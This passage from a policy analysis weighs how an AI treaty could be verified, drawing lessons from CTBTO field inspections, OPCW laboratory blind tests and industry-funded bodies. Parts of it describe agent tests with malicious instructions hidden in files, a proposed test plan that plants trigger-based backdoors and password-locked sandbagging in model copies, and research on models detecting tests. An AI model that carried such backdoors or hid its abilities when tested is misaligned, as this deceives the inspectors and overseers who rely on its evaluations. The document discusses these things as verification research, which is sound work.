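| Cost | About $6 million, plus $900,000 from the EU and equipment from eight states | About $10 million, plus contributed equipment worth more than $10 million | N$150 million (roughly $9 million) |

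### Kazakhstan, 2008

The first exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet nuclear test site. In the scenario, the state of Arcania said a tremor was an earthquake, but its rival, Fiducia, suspected a nuclear test. Forty inspectors led by Wang Jun had 17 days of field work to determine the cause, and the Kazakh hosts limited them to six hours in the field each day.

Those 40 people could have spent at most 680 person-days searching, but Arms Control Today reports that the exercise took about 6,000 person-days in the field. Drivers, hosts, controllers, observers and camp staff account for most of the difference. Counting only inspectors would badly underestimate the number of people needed for such an expedition, though inspecting a data centre near an airport would take far fewer people.

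The inspectors found most of the dozen or so clues that the organisers had planted, including a new concrete cover on a borehole and an orange trailer with no obvious purpose. They couldn't tell whether the clues formed a pattern, and they refused to rule out parts of the search area. Their instruments performed well. A network of 28 small groups of seismic sensors picked up blasts that weren't part of the exercise, equivalent to a few kilograms of dynamite, which local people had apparently set off nearby.

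The sharpest dispute concerned the trailer. Arcania closed the area around it and restricted access to the surrounding land, which Wang considered a breach of the treaty. The British expert John Walker, playing Arcania's chief representative, told him to take it or leave it, and Wang announced that his team would pack up. They settled on an extra flight over the site with radiation detectors. On the second-to-last day of inspections, Walker let Wang approach the trailer but collected the soil sample himself.

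Arcania had been preparing to test a weapon when a real earthquake struck, but it had not tested one. The trailer was meant to hold the instruments. Wang's team correctly reported no proof of a nuclear explosion. Wang called the scenario "very dubious", because the treaty doesn't ban test preparations and the organisers had told his team to look for a test. Walker replied that a real team might also find nothing and would have to investigate false leads. Walker had the better argument, because a team that always expects a violation may start to see violations everywhere, and a false accusation could destroy a treaty just as a missed violation could.

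Computer-controlled generators also kept failing on Kazakh diesel, and bad weather delayed the first flights. Because the hosts did not allow soil sampling or the analysis of air samples, the controllers had to invent laboratory results and then struggled to reconcile them with real readings. Drilling was too expensive to try, at several million dollars a hole.

The inspectors also worked from a temporary 174-page manual, because the draft of the real one had grown to 766 pages and many passages were disputed. Using the temporary manual exposed two gaps in the rules: nobody had settled whether the host could comment on the inspectors' interim report before it went to Vienna, or what to do with information that inspectors picked up by accident. An AI treaty would need a firm answer to the second question, since an inspector who glimpses a developer's training code can't give back what they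 learned.

The United States took no official part. In 2001 the Bush administration had stopped funding the CTBTO's inspection work and boycotted talks about inspections, which severely set back preparations. A large contributor can therefore weaken one kind of verification while still paying for the rest.

### Jordan, 2014

The second exercise was larger, had American support and took more than two and a half years to prepare. According to the CTBTO, a group of outside experts began work on the scenario in March 2012, met nine times and held a dress rehearsal two months before the exercise began. Participants also trained in China, Italy, Hungary and Austria. Specialists from the United States, Russia, China and Israel helped write the scenario, so rivals who distrusted each other's inspectors still agreed on what a fair test would look like.

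*Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) is a technical observer's detailed account of a field exercise. In the scenario, Alluvia accused its neighbour Maridia of a nuclear test near the Dead Sea. The organisers examined 150 possible locations for the planted evidence. They set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them.

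Forty inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty allows on land, up from 10 in the Kazakhstan exercise. In the first ten days they carried out 137 field missions and marked 29 areas of interest. They soon concentrated on two, an old quarry and a hillside with a locked door. Maridia closed off the quarry and delayed the team's equipment for sampling underground gas. When the equipment arrived, the inspectors found two forms of xenon and one of argon, which together pointed strongly to a nuclear explosion. Maridia blamed a medical isotope plant and a spilled tracer, but the inspectors had found the right place.

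Experts who spoke to Mackby pointed out several mistakes. Some inspectors overlooked obvious clues, and the team took too few samples and underestimated travel times. A camera and some radiation detectors failed, probably because staff had not run them often enough while they were in storage. One inspector broke the rules by accident when the cap of a pipe came off in his hand, and Maridia threatened to bar him from the site. More practice could correct most of these problems, which is a good reason to hold exercises more often.

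Published figures for the exercise's cost differ. Mackby counts $10 million from the secretariat and another $10 million in contributions, while Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* estimates $10.3 million, including gifts in kind. The CTBTO put the total at around $10 million but separately valued the contributed equipment at more than that. The most likely explanation is that the lower totals leave out most of the equipment's value. Cash spending alone came to about $250,000 per inspector for five weeks, more than a senior UN specialist earns in a year.

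John Walker, who headed the evaluation, had played Arcania's representative six years earlier. In CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, he judged the exercise a success "on its own terms" and better than the one in Kazakhstan. Few people have this experience, so the same experts tend to design, play and judge the exercises. An AI secretariat would face the same shortage at first, so it should let some outsiders with no stake in the result see the raw scores.

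### A twelve-year gap

The CTBTO chose Sri Lanka to host the third exercise in 2025. That January, the Sri Lankan government was still preparing and expected the event to bring in more than €10 million (Sri Lanka Ministry of Defence, *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). In November, the CTBTO (2025) named Namibia as the host for 2026 without explaining the change.

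The Namibian exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes a search area that includes the Rössing uranium mine and soil naturally rich in uranium. Radiation from these sources makes the test harder because it can hide or imitate the evidence. Inspectors in a data centre would have a similar problem, since lawful computing can look much like forbidden training. About 100 experts met for the first review workshop four months after the Jordan exercise, so detailed findings from Namibia are unlikely before 2027.

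A twelve-year gap between full rehearsals is long even for nuclear test inspections. If an AI inspectorate practised that rarely, it would be rehearsing on equipment that data centres had scrapped years earlier.

### Keeping a roster ready

The CTBTO keeps a roster of about 170 "surrogate inspectors" instead of a standing force. They are called surrogates because the CTBTO can't appoint real inspectors until the test-ban treaty takes effect. According to the CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*, people stay on the roster as long as their government keeps nominating them, they refresh their skills and they stay physically fit.

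The CTBTO trained inspector candidates in three long cycles, the last of which ended in 2021. An advanced course in that cycle took 70 candidates from 44 countries to a South African test range for almost three weeks in 2018, according to the organisation. It has since switched to continuous training, so newcomers can join without waiting for another cycle. Week-long introductory courses bring in more candidates, and one in Slovakia attracted 62 people from 32 countries. The CTBTO also records its lectures so people on the roster can use them as refreshers.

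A roster of 170 for a team of 40 means 4.25 trained people for each place on the team. This is close to UNMOVIC's ratio of about 4.5, though only UNMOVIC's figure comes from a real deployment. If these ratios held for AI, a secretariat that wanted to call up 100 part-time inspectors at once would need to train between 425 and 450.

The exercises have not tested whether roster members can leave their jobs within days, because everyone knew the dates long in advance. They have not fully tested the equipment deadline either. Mackby writes that all 150 tonnes left for Jordan within the six days, but the CTBTO reports that some equipment travelled by sea and that staff did some support work ahead of time. The secretariat could test roster members' availability cheaply by phoning them all without warning and counting how many could board a plane by the end of the week.

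UNMOVIC had to train a new force of inspectors. Its first course opened in New York in July 2000, seven months after the Security Council created the commission, and lasted about a month. Trainees studied the commission's legal powers, Iraq's past weapons programmes, inspection methods, safety, and the country's history and culture. Later courses took place in cities including Paris, Vienna and Ottawa, with trainees from dozens of countries. The first graduates then waited more than two years for Iraq to admit them.

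This record shows that a new body with secure funding can have its first trained inspectors within about eight months, which is encouraging but still twice as long as the 120 days in MIRI's treaty. UNMOVIC could also recruit people who already understood missiles or microbiology. A month would be enough to teach an experienced data-centre engineer the rules of inspection, but far too short to teach a career inspector how to read training code.

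### Hosts who follow a script

In both completed reviews of these exercises, the host gave way in time for the inspectors to finish. The stand-off in Kazakhstan ended after an evening of talks. In Jordan, Maridia's representative warned that permission for the gas-sampling machines would normally take three weeks, but the machines were in use within days. The control team had to ensure that the exercise met its objectives, and a host who refused outright would have wasted two years of preparation and $10 million.

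A determined state would have no such motive. It could refuse visas, invent a safety emergency, replace its experts with officials who knew nothing, or end the inspections, as Iraq did in 1998. It would also have years to plan its deception and could choose a moment when the great powers were distracted. Maridia's team had only about 25 people, many doing several jobs. A real government would send more people and have the support of an intelligence service.

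Organisers should write a refusal into the scenario to test whether the secretariat's lawyers and managers know what to do next. They could also have the host threaten to withhold its dues, which an AI secretariat would have most reason to fear. But the players would know that no money was at stake and that everyone would go home on the same day. Exercises can therefore measure skill and expose bad procedures, but the best evidence on defiance still comes from real cases such as Iraq.

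### Confirming a claim without seeing the secret

Rehearsals of warhead dismantlement are a closer match for checking a hall full of confidential models than searches of a desert for radioactive gas, which have little in common with that work. In these rehearsals, inspectors must confirm that a state has taken a nuclear weapon apart without learning how the weapon works.

Britain and Norway held the first such exercise between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons, in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles so that no real weapon secrets were at risk, with Norway playing the nuclear power, "Torland", and Britain the inspecting state, "Luvania". A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium, and the inspectors tracked it through dismantling with seals, photographs and radiation measurements.

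The main tool was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only a yes or a no. It works in four steps:

1. Both sides agree on a property that a real item must have, such as radiation at certain energies.
2. A detector measures the sealed container.
3. A simple computer inside the device compares the reading with the agreed standard.
4. A green or red light shows the result, and the device discards the reading.

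The host worries that the box might leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that it might always show green. The two countries therefore designed it together from simple parts. A further safeguard is to build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

Inspectors can use seals and barriers to confirm that the same object went through the whole process, but not that it was a genuine weapon at the start, because a skilled host might present a fake that emits the right radiation. Data centres pose the same problem. Inspectors could confirm that a declared program ran on declared chips without knowing whether the program did what its owner said.

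Germany and France organised larger exercises at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022, with inspectors from several countries. The inspectors could not watch the dismantling, so they searched the empty room beforehand, checked what went in and out, and searched again afterwards for hidden nuclear material. Inspectors could check a hall of AI chips in much the same way, by counting the hardware and monitoring the cables at its boundary. However, an operator can copy a trained model over a cable or erase it, leaving nothing to find in the room, whereas plutonium gives off radiation wherever it is.

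### A first exercise in a data centre

No one appears to have published the results of a mock data-centre inspection in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested only individual methods, such as software that recognises AI training.

A modest first exercise could use a hall with 1,024 H100 chips, rented from a company that volunteered. The host team would declare that every chip was running finished models for customers. A dozen inspectors would have ten days, a floor plan, the chip inventory, power meters and a limited right to question staff. Before each trial, the control team would secretly draw one of four situations by lot.

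| Situation | What the host does | What a good team could find |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Runs only the declared work | Nothing wrong |
| Missing chips | Replaces 16 chips with dead ones carrying copied labels | Chips that fail a short calculation |
| Hidden training | Trains a model on 64 chips | Heavy traffic among a few machines and steady power use |
| Disguised training | Does the same in short bursts, with false logs | Logged results that trusted chips cannot reproduce |

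At half speed, 64 H100s reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval, in about 3.6 days. By the sampling formula given earlier, inspectors would have to test about 147 of the 1,024 chips to have a 90% chance of catching the 16 missing ones.

Evaluators would score each team on violations caught, false accusations, hours of work and secrets leaked. To test for leaks, the host could hide a made-up technical trick in its code, and the evaluators could check whether the inspectors' notes revealed it. The exercises must include trials in which the host has broken no rules, because otherwise a team that reported a violation every time would score perfectly on the first two measures.

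One trial would reveal very little about how often inspectors succeed. If they catch the cheat in all of *n* independent trials, the lowest true success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

*r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

A single success is consistent with a success rate as low as 5%, and ten in a row with a rate as low as 74%. It takes 29 in a row to show that the rate is at least 90%. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, ten days in the hall would cost about $740,000 in computing, so ten trials would cost about $7.4 million. That is less than the CTBTO spent on Jordan, but it excludes staff and travel. Giving recorded meter readings to many teams would be cheaper, but a trick that fooled one team would probably fool the others, so their results would not count as independent trials.

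The organisers could make the host team less cooperative by giving it several months to prepare and a cash prize for each violation the inspectors miss. The team should include engineers who have run large clusters, since they know which faults and odd readings inspectors are likely to accept as normal. The team still could not ask a chip maker to alter the hardware in secret, as a government might.

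## Certified laboratories and their blind tests

Laboratory tests are much easier to repeat than a mock inspection, which tests one team once and can cost millions. The OPCW has run laboratory tests since 1996. It adds chosen chemicals to samples, sends the same set to about thirty laboratories and compares their reports with what it added. These tests come closer to a controlled experiment than anything else in treaty verification.

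### Why treaty bodies send samples out

IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cloths, because stray particles of uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that the agency's own laboratory near Vienna can handle at most 20% of these environmental samples. Laboratories in member states analyse the rest. Few places have the equipment and skills for this work. One is the University of Western Australia, which uses an ion probe to study the particles, according to Microscopy Australia.

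The OPCW has less routine work to send to outside laboratories. Its inspectors usually analyse samples from chemical plants on the spot. Samples from an alleged nerve-agent attack need much more thorough analysis, but years may pass between such cases, leaving permanent specialists with little to do. A finding is also harder to dismiss when laboratories in several countries agree on it.

Both reasons apply to AI, and national AI institutes already employ some of the people who can test advanced models.

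### How a laboratory qualifies

Any laboratory in a member state can apply to become an OPCW designated laboratory. Beginners usually start with an easier competency test, and the OPCW can pair them with an experienced laboratory for training, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The full test then works like this:

1. An experienced laboratory prepares the samples. Another helps the secretariat to check the answers.
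2. The participants have 15 days to identify the added chemicals and submit data that prove each identification.
3. The secretariat grades the reports. An A means that a laboratory proved every chemical. In the latest round, which used seven chemicals, a B meant six, a C meant more found than missed, and a D meant fewer than half.
4. The participants discuss the preliminary results and have two weeks to comment.
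5. A laboratory that made a mistake must explain the cause and the remedy before it can take another test.

To be designated, a laboratory needs outside accreditation of its quality system. It must also have taken at least three of the last five tests and earned three A's, or two A's and a B, in its own last three. It must then normally take a test every year. If its grades slip, the director-general can suspend or withdraw the designation, and either way the laboratory stops receiving samples from real cases.

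Requiring three good results in a row filters out laboratories that were lucky once. If a laboratory has a chance *a* of an A and *b* of a B in each test, and its results are independent, its chance of qualifying on three tests is

*P* = *a*³ + 3*a*²*b*

A laboratory that gets an A 90% of the time and a B otherwise has a 97% chance of getting at least two A's and nothing below a B in three tests. One that performs like the average participant in the latest round, with 48% A's and 32% B's, has a 33% chance.

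### Recent grades

That round, the fifty-eighth, ran from October 2025 to March 2026. According to the OPCW (2026), the 25 regular participants received twelve A's, eight B's, three C's and two D's.

The designated laboratories did far better than the others. All eleven laboratories that had a designation in good standing and took part as regular participants got an A. Of the eleven with no designation, only Slovakia's got an A. The remaining three laboratories, in India, Japan and Romania, were designated but had poor recent grades, and each got a B. The system therefore seems to identify laboratories that perform reliably, at least when they know they are being graded.

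The laboratories lost most of their marks for weak proof. The 25 laboratories had 175 chemicals to find between them. They failed to report a chemical five times, but 23 times they reported the right one without enough data to support it. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data were insufficient for every one. This grading is sensible because a correct answer without proof can't help a secretariat accuse a government.

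Published grades can overstate how well the participants did as a group. According to the OPCW (2026), laboratories in a separate trial test on biological toxins received 21 A's, three B's and two D's. Another three withdrew after the samples arrived, and all three gave a justification. Counting the withdrawals as failures would lower the share of A's from 81% to 72%. A certification scheme for AI should publish withdrawals next to the grades, as the OPCW does.

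The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, with four of the laboratories suspended. Judging by their grades, the suspended ones are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States have two laboratories each. Brazil has the only one in Latin America, and Africa has none, though laboratories in Nigeria and South Africa got B's in the latest round. Most of the 29 belong to armed forces or defence research agencies, so the OPCW's independence has to come from how it uses the laboratories rather than from who owns them.

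### From a real sample to a finding

In a disputed case, OPCW inspectors collect the samples themselves, seal them and record everyone who handles them. The secretariat splits each sample and sends the parts to at least two designated laboratories. It adds controls, such as a clean sample of the same material and one with a known chemical added. The laboratories don't know which is which, and the OPCW doesn't reveal which laboratories it used.

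Proficiency tests can show that a laboratory is skilled but not that it is honest. A government laboratory could earn an A every year and still lie in the one case that mattered to its government. Hidden controls sent with the real samples make up for this weakness, because a laboratory that wants to falsify a result has to guess which sample to lie about and is exposed if it guesses wrong.

### Salisbury, 2018

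Russia challenged this system after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. Britain's laboratory at Porton Down identified a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia. Russia denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, which the OPCW's Executive Council rejected by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

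Porton Down is a designated laboratory, but OPCW inspectors took their own blood and environmental samples and sent them to other designated laboratories rather than rely on its result. On 12 April the OPCW announced that those laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that one of the laboratories, at Spiez in Switzerland, had also found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and that the OPCW had left this out of its report. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put an ingredient of BZ into a control sample unrelated to Salisbury. If so, the finding that Lavrov presented as evidence of a cover-up showed that Spiez had passed a hidden test.

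The OPCW's answer was good, but outsiders had to take its word for what it had put in the control. An AI secretariat could avoid this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of its list of controls before sending out samples. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If someone later challenged a result, the secretariat could release the list, and anyone could check that it matched the hash.

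The laboratories could identify the chemical that poisoned the Skripals but not who used it, and Russia continued to deny responsibility. Even so, in November 2019 the members of the OPCW, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals.

### The two nuclear networks

The IAEA and the CTBTO also use outside laboratories but pay for them differently.

| | OPCW | IAEA | CTBTO |
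|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 29, including 4 suspended | 26 | 16 planned, 14 certified |
| Main work | Samples from disputed cases | Nuclear material and swipes from inspections | Second analysis of samples from monitoring stations |
| Who pays | Home countries pay to build and maintain the laboratories | Member states donate some of the analysis | The CTBTO pays a fee for each analysis |
| Quality checks | Graded tests and hidden controls | Regular comparisons between laboratories | Proficiency tests and routine quality checks |
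| Location | 24 countries, none in Africa | 13 countries and the European Commission, none in Africa | One in each of 16 countries, including South Africa |

The IAEA's laboratories are the most geographically concentrated. In March 2023, seven of the 26 were American, according to *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page by Savannah River National Laboratory, which is one of the seven. The IAEA lists none in South Asia or the Middle East. The CTBTO's 16 laboratories are spread more evenly because negotiators wrote them into the treaty, which also makes it harder to replace one that performs poorly.

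Donated analysis is cheap for the IAEA, but the supply depends on governments. Britain's support programme analysed 22 swipes in 2015–16, according to the UK government. The number of environmental samples rose from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade, while the network hardly grew. Balsley and colleagues found that, as a result, each sample took about a month longer to process than in 2019. Qualifying a new laboratory takes two to five years, so the agency can't quickly make up a shortage.

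Paying laboratories a fee for each sample should make it easier to expand testing, because it gives them a reason to accept more samples. It also gives the secretariat a contract to enforce if results are late. An AI secretariat should pay these fees from assessed contributions, like the rest of its inspection costs.

The organiser can buy its test material instead of making it. In 2022 the CTBTO invited companies to supply radioactive sources for its proficiency tests (CTBTO, *Provision of Sources for a Proficiency Test Exercises (PTE)*, 2022). An organiser that buys the material needs fewer staff, but the supplier then knows the correct results.

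### Joint tests by AI institutes

The international network of national AI institutes has held three joint testing exercises. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

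The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were harmful requests. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. Still others were innocent requests with a trap, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password. The institutes tested a large closed model and a smaller open one, both unnamed, in English and eight other languages. Two other models and human reviewers graded the results.

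This exercise is weak evidence of whether independent laboratories would reach the same answer, because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. The other institutes mostly translated tasks and graded results in their own languages, although France and South Korea also tried their own variations. The main measure of disagreement compared human graders with model graders rather than one institute with another.

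The grades also mixed safety with competence. In the tasks with a trap, an agent failed if it leaked the password, refused the innocent request, or couldn't operate the tools. An inspectorate would need to separate these outcomes, because a model's incompetence wouldn't violate a treaty.

A second part of the exercise, on hacking, came closer to a comparison of laboratories. Three members, including the EU AI Office, ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Seah and colleagues examine two faults in the method that might make results for the same model differ in this part: the wording of the prompts and bugs in the virtual machines that the agents were supposed to attack.

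People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In a later test of agents handling private data, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) warned that human and automated graders may differ because they assess a task and its context differently. OPCW graders rarely have this difficulty because they know which seven chemicals are in the sample.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has begun to standardise its methods. Its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells testers to grade every model by the same criteria and to check automated graders against human judgement. It does not cover tests of agents or of a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, which an inspectorate would need most. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation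 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### A blind test for AI laboratories

The joint exercises test models and methods, but a certification scheme would have to grade the laboratories. The secretariat could make twelve copies of an open model, alter some of them, and send the same twelve to every laboratory.

| Copies | What the secretariat does | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
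| 5 | Leaves them unchanged | No violation |
| 3 | Retrains them on something harmless, such as cookery | No violation |
| 2 | Trains them to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain invented company | The trigger and its effect |
| 2 | Trains them to hide their hacking skills unless the user gives a password | The true level of skill |

The blind tests need to include harmlessly retrained copies of the model because a laboratory could otherwise report any change as suspicious. The secretariat should also vary the numbers of harmless copies and violations from round to round so that nobody can work out how many violations are left to find.

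Each laboratory would get one score for detection and another for false alarms. Like the OPCW, the secretariat should give credit only for findings backed by proof. The laboratory would have to submit the exact prompts and settings that produced the reported behaviour, and a second laboratory would try to reproduce it.

Twelve copies are too few to grade a laboratory reliably. A laboratory that raised no false alarms on the eight innocent copies could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 31%, by the 95% standard used earlier for mock inspections. After three perfect rounds, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12% and its detection rate as low as 78%. These limits are slightly optimistic because copies of one model are not fully independent.

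Even a low false-alarm rate can make most accusations wrong. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 models that laboratories examine violate the treaty, and that a laboratory catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant models. It would flag nine violating models and about 50 compliant ones, so about 15% of its accusations would be correct. If the secretariat acted only when two laboratories agreed, and their errors were independent, it would flag about eight violating models and between two and three compliant ones. About 77% of accusations would then be correct, but the secretariat would miss about one more violation. Laboratories that used the same testing software would tend to make the same mistakes, so the secretariat should choose pairs that use different methods.

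Computing would be a small part of the cost. Each laboratory would spend about $97,000 per round if it used 64 H100 chips for three weeks at $3 per chip per hour. Two rounds a year for 20 laboratories would cost about $3.9 million, plus staff costs.

A small experiment suggests that such tests are practical. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. One model and four teams are too few to establish a success rate, but the result is a reason not to certify laboratories with full access and then only let them send prompts in a real case.

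### Where models differ from chemicals

Copying a model is easier than splitting a soil sample, whose halves may contain different amounts of a chemical. Copies of a model are identical, which can be confirmed by comparing their hashes. Matching hashes don't prove that the company handed over the model it uses, so inspectors themselves would have to copy it from the running machines.

Most of the other differences between testing chemicals and testing AI models make the work harder. A nerve agent is the same substance whichever laboratory examines it, but a model's behaviour depends on the prompt, the tools it can use and settings such as how long it can work on a problem. According to the network's guidance, testers who use default settings may miss some of a model's abilities. Two skilled laboratories could therefore disagree without either making a mistake. The secretariat could have them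 exchange prompts and settings after their first reports, then repeat the tests before it treated the difference as an error.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a laboratory needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the behaviour depends on a secret password, random prompts will almost never find it. A clean result for a model therefore means only that the laboratory's prompts did not bring out the behaviour, whereas a clean result from a chemical laboratory means that the substance was absent or below a known limit.

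Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test conversations from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Laboratories could make tests harder to recognise by building them from real users' requests, but companies would have to supply the requests and the laboratories would have to protect the users' privacy.

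Planted behaviour may be a poor substitute for behaviour that a government has hidden. The secretariat would create it in days with known techniques, and laboratories would learn to look for traces of those techniques. A government trying to hide a violation would use different ones. OPCW laboratories face a milder form of this problem because they mostly look for chemicals related to known weapons and would find an unfamiliar one harder to identify.

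Secrecy would be the most expensive difference between AI verification laboratories and existing treaty laboratories. A stolen soil sample is worth little, but the weights of a leading model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could run them immediately. Treaty laboratories already attract spies. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters. According to the Dutch government, the men had planned to go on to the laboratory at Spiez.

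The proficiency tests would avoid this risk because they would use open models. In real cases, the secretariat could keep the suspect model in a secure facility and have the laboratories send people and test software there. The tests would have to stay hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. The laboratories would need full access to the weights but no way to take them away. Such a facility would cost much more than mailing sample bottles to thirty laboratories, and the secretariat would have more to guard.

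The present network would also be a weak basis for settling disputes between the United States and China, because China is not a member and most members are American allies. NIST (2026), the American agency that houses the US testing centre, says the centre will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". The agency that Chesterman and Hall propose could bring the network's work under a global body and extend the capacity to test beyond wealthy states. The OPCW's results are encouraging on this point, since Chinese, Iranian, Pakistani and Russian laboratories all got A's in the latest round, as did British and American ones.

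An AI secretariat could open its blind tests to laboratories from any member state and use hidden controls to check the laboratories' honesty in real cases. If it held two rounds of tests a year and required three good results, the first laboratories would qualify after about 18 months. The tests would therefore have to begin well before the treaty took effect, perhaps under a preparatory commission like the CTBTO's.

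## International bodies funded by charges on industry

A verification secretariat needs steady funding for inspectors, exercises and laboratories, but a large member can withhold its assessed dues. Some international bodies reduce this risk by charging companies. These charges fund oil spill compensation, patent registration and the supervision of social media. Most are small, and only a few fund checks on the companies that owe them.

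### Oil companies and spill compensation

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), in London, compensate people who lose money when a tanker spills oil. The main one, the 1992 Fund, has 122 member states, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. Its money comes from companies and public bodies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year. IOPC Funds (2025) describe how the system works:

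1. Each government reports the name of every large receiver and the amount of oil it received.
2. The fund's Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, decides how much money the fund needs.
3. The fund divides that sum by the total tonnage to get a rate.
4. The director sends each company an invoice, and the company pays the fund directly. Its government owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay.

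For general expenses due in March 2026, the calculation was:

£8 million ÷ 1.445 billion tonnes ≈ 0.55 pence per tonne

Separate levies for three past spills brought the total to £34.5 million and the combined rate to about 2.4 pence per tonne. A company that received 10 million tonnes of oil, worth several billion pounds, in each of the relevant years owed about £236,000.

The fund's published levies from 1996 to 2025 add up to about £780 million. The levies vary a lot because the fund charges only what it expects to spend. In four of those years it charged nothing for general expenses, but one spill off South Korea in 2007 cost the companies £131.5 million. The fund also returns money it doesn't use. After the *Erika* sank off France in 1999, companies paid £118 million and later got £51.2 million back.

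When the base shrinks, the fund raises its rate to make up the difference, so its income does not fall. Judging by the published rates, the amount of oil received fell by about 14% between 2018 and 2020. The fund still levied £12.2 million for general expenses on the oil received in 2020, five times as much as on the oil received in 2018.

Companies nearly always pay. By November 2025, the fund had collected 99.58% of everything it had ever levied, leaving about £3 million outstanding (IOPC Funds, 2025). Governments are less reliable about submitting their oil reports. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 30 member states with missing reports, including the Dominican Republic, which is 26 years behind.

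The fund has two ways to put pressure on states that fall behind. If a government is two years late with its reports, or its companies are two years late with their payments, the fund delays compensation for that government's own clean-up costs. Fishers and other private victims still get their money. This rule applied to 16 states at the end of 2025. Since 2023 the director has also been able to bill companies using estimates from outside data. Panama and Senegal have recently filed their missing reports, and the fund has billed their companies. In November 2025 the members also tightened the rules for states whose missing reports cost the fund money, although one delegation objected that the treaties don't allow the fund to delay valid claims.

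An AI treaty that copied this system would rely on governments to report their companies' chips, so the secretariat would need the same power to send invoices based on its own estimates.

Sanctions have also interfered with payments. Iran says it has tried several times to pay its overdue contributions but that banking restrictions stopped the transfers. The fund has suspended interest on the debt, and Iran has suggested paying through the UN's development agency. Iran also asked for leniency for other countries in its position, according to *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* in Lloyd's List. American financial sanctions on a Chinese AI company could block its payments in the same way, so a treaty should name a permitted payment route in advance.

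The payers are fairly concentrated in a few countries. Importers in India received 17% of the oil in 2024, and those in the top five countries received about half. In 2006 a related fund capped Japanese companies' share of its total levy at 20%, although they had received almost 32% of the oil. Companies elsewhere paid more to cover the difference. The two countries that matter most for AI are largely absent. The United States never joined and has its own spill fund, and in China the 1992 treaty applies only to Hong Kong.

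### The EU's fee on large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online content, is a closer model for an inspectorate because it makes companies pay for their own supervision. The European Commission directly supervises online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. There were 24 such services at the end of 2025. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission has since added WhatsApp and, in August 2026, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. The addition of ChatGPT brings OpenAI under this industry-funded system.

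Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and divides the sum among the services, mainly by their number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. The fee therefore also depends on whether a provider made a profit, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. A provider that made a loss pays nothing, and the others cover its share. Under the same rule, an AI developer with a billion users would pay no fee if it made a loss.

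The table uses figures from two European Commission reports, both titled *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025, 2026). The lawsuits are those still open in March 2026.

| Year of the fee | Amount charged | Spent on supervision the next year | Lawsuits against that year's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About €45.2 million | €45.8 million | 2 |
| 2024 | €58.2 million | €42.6 million | 3 |
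| 2025 | €54.8 million | Not yet reported | 6 |

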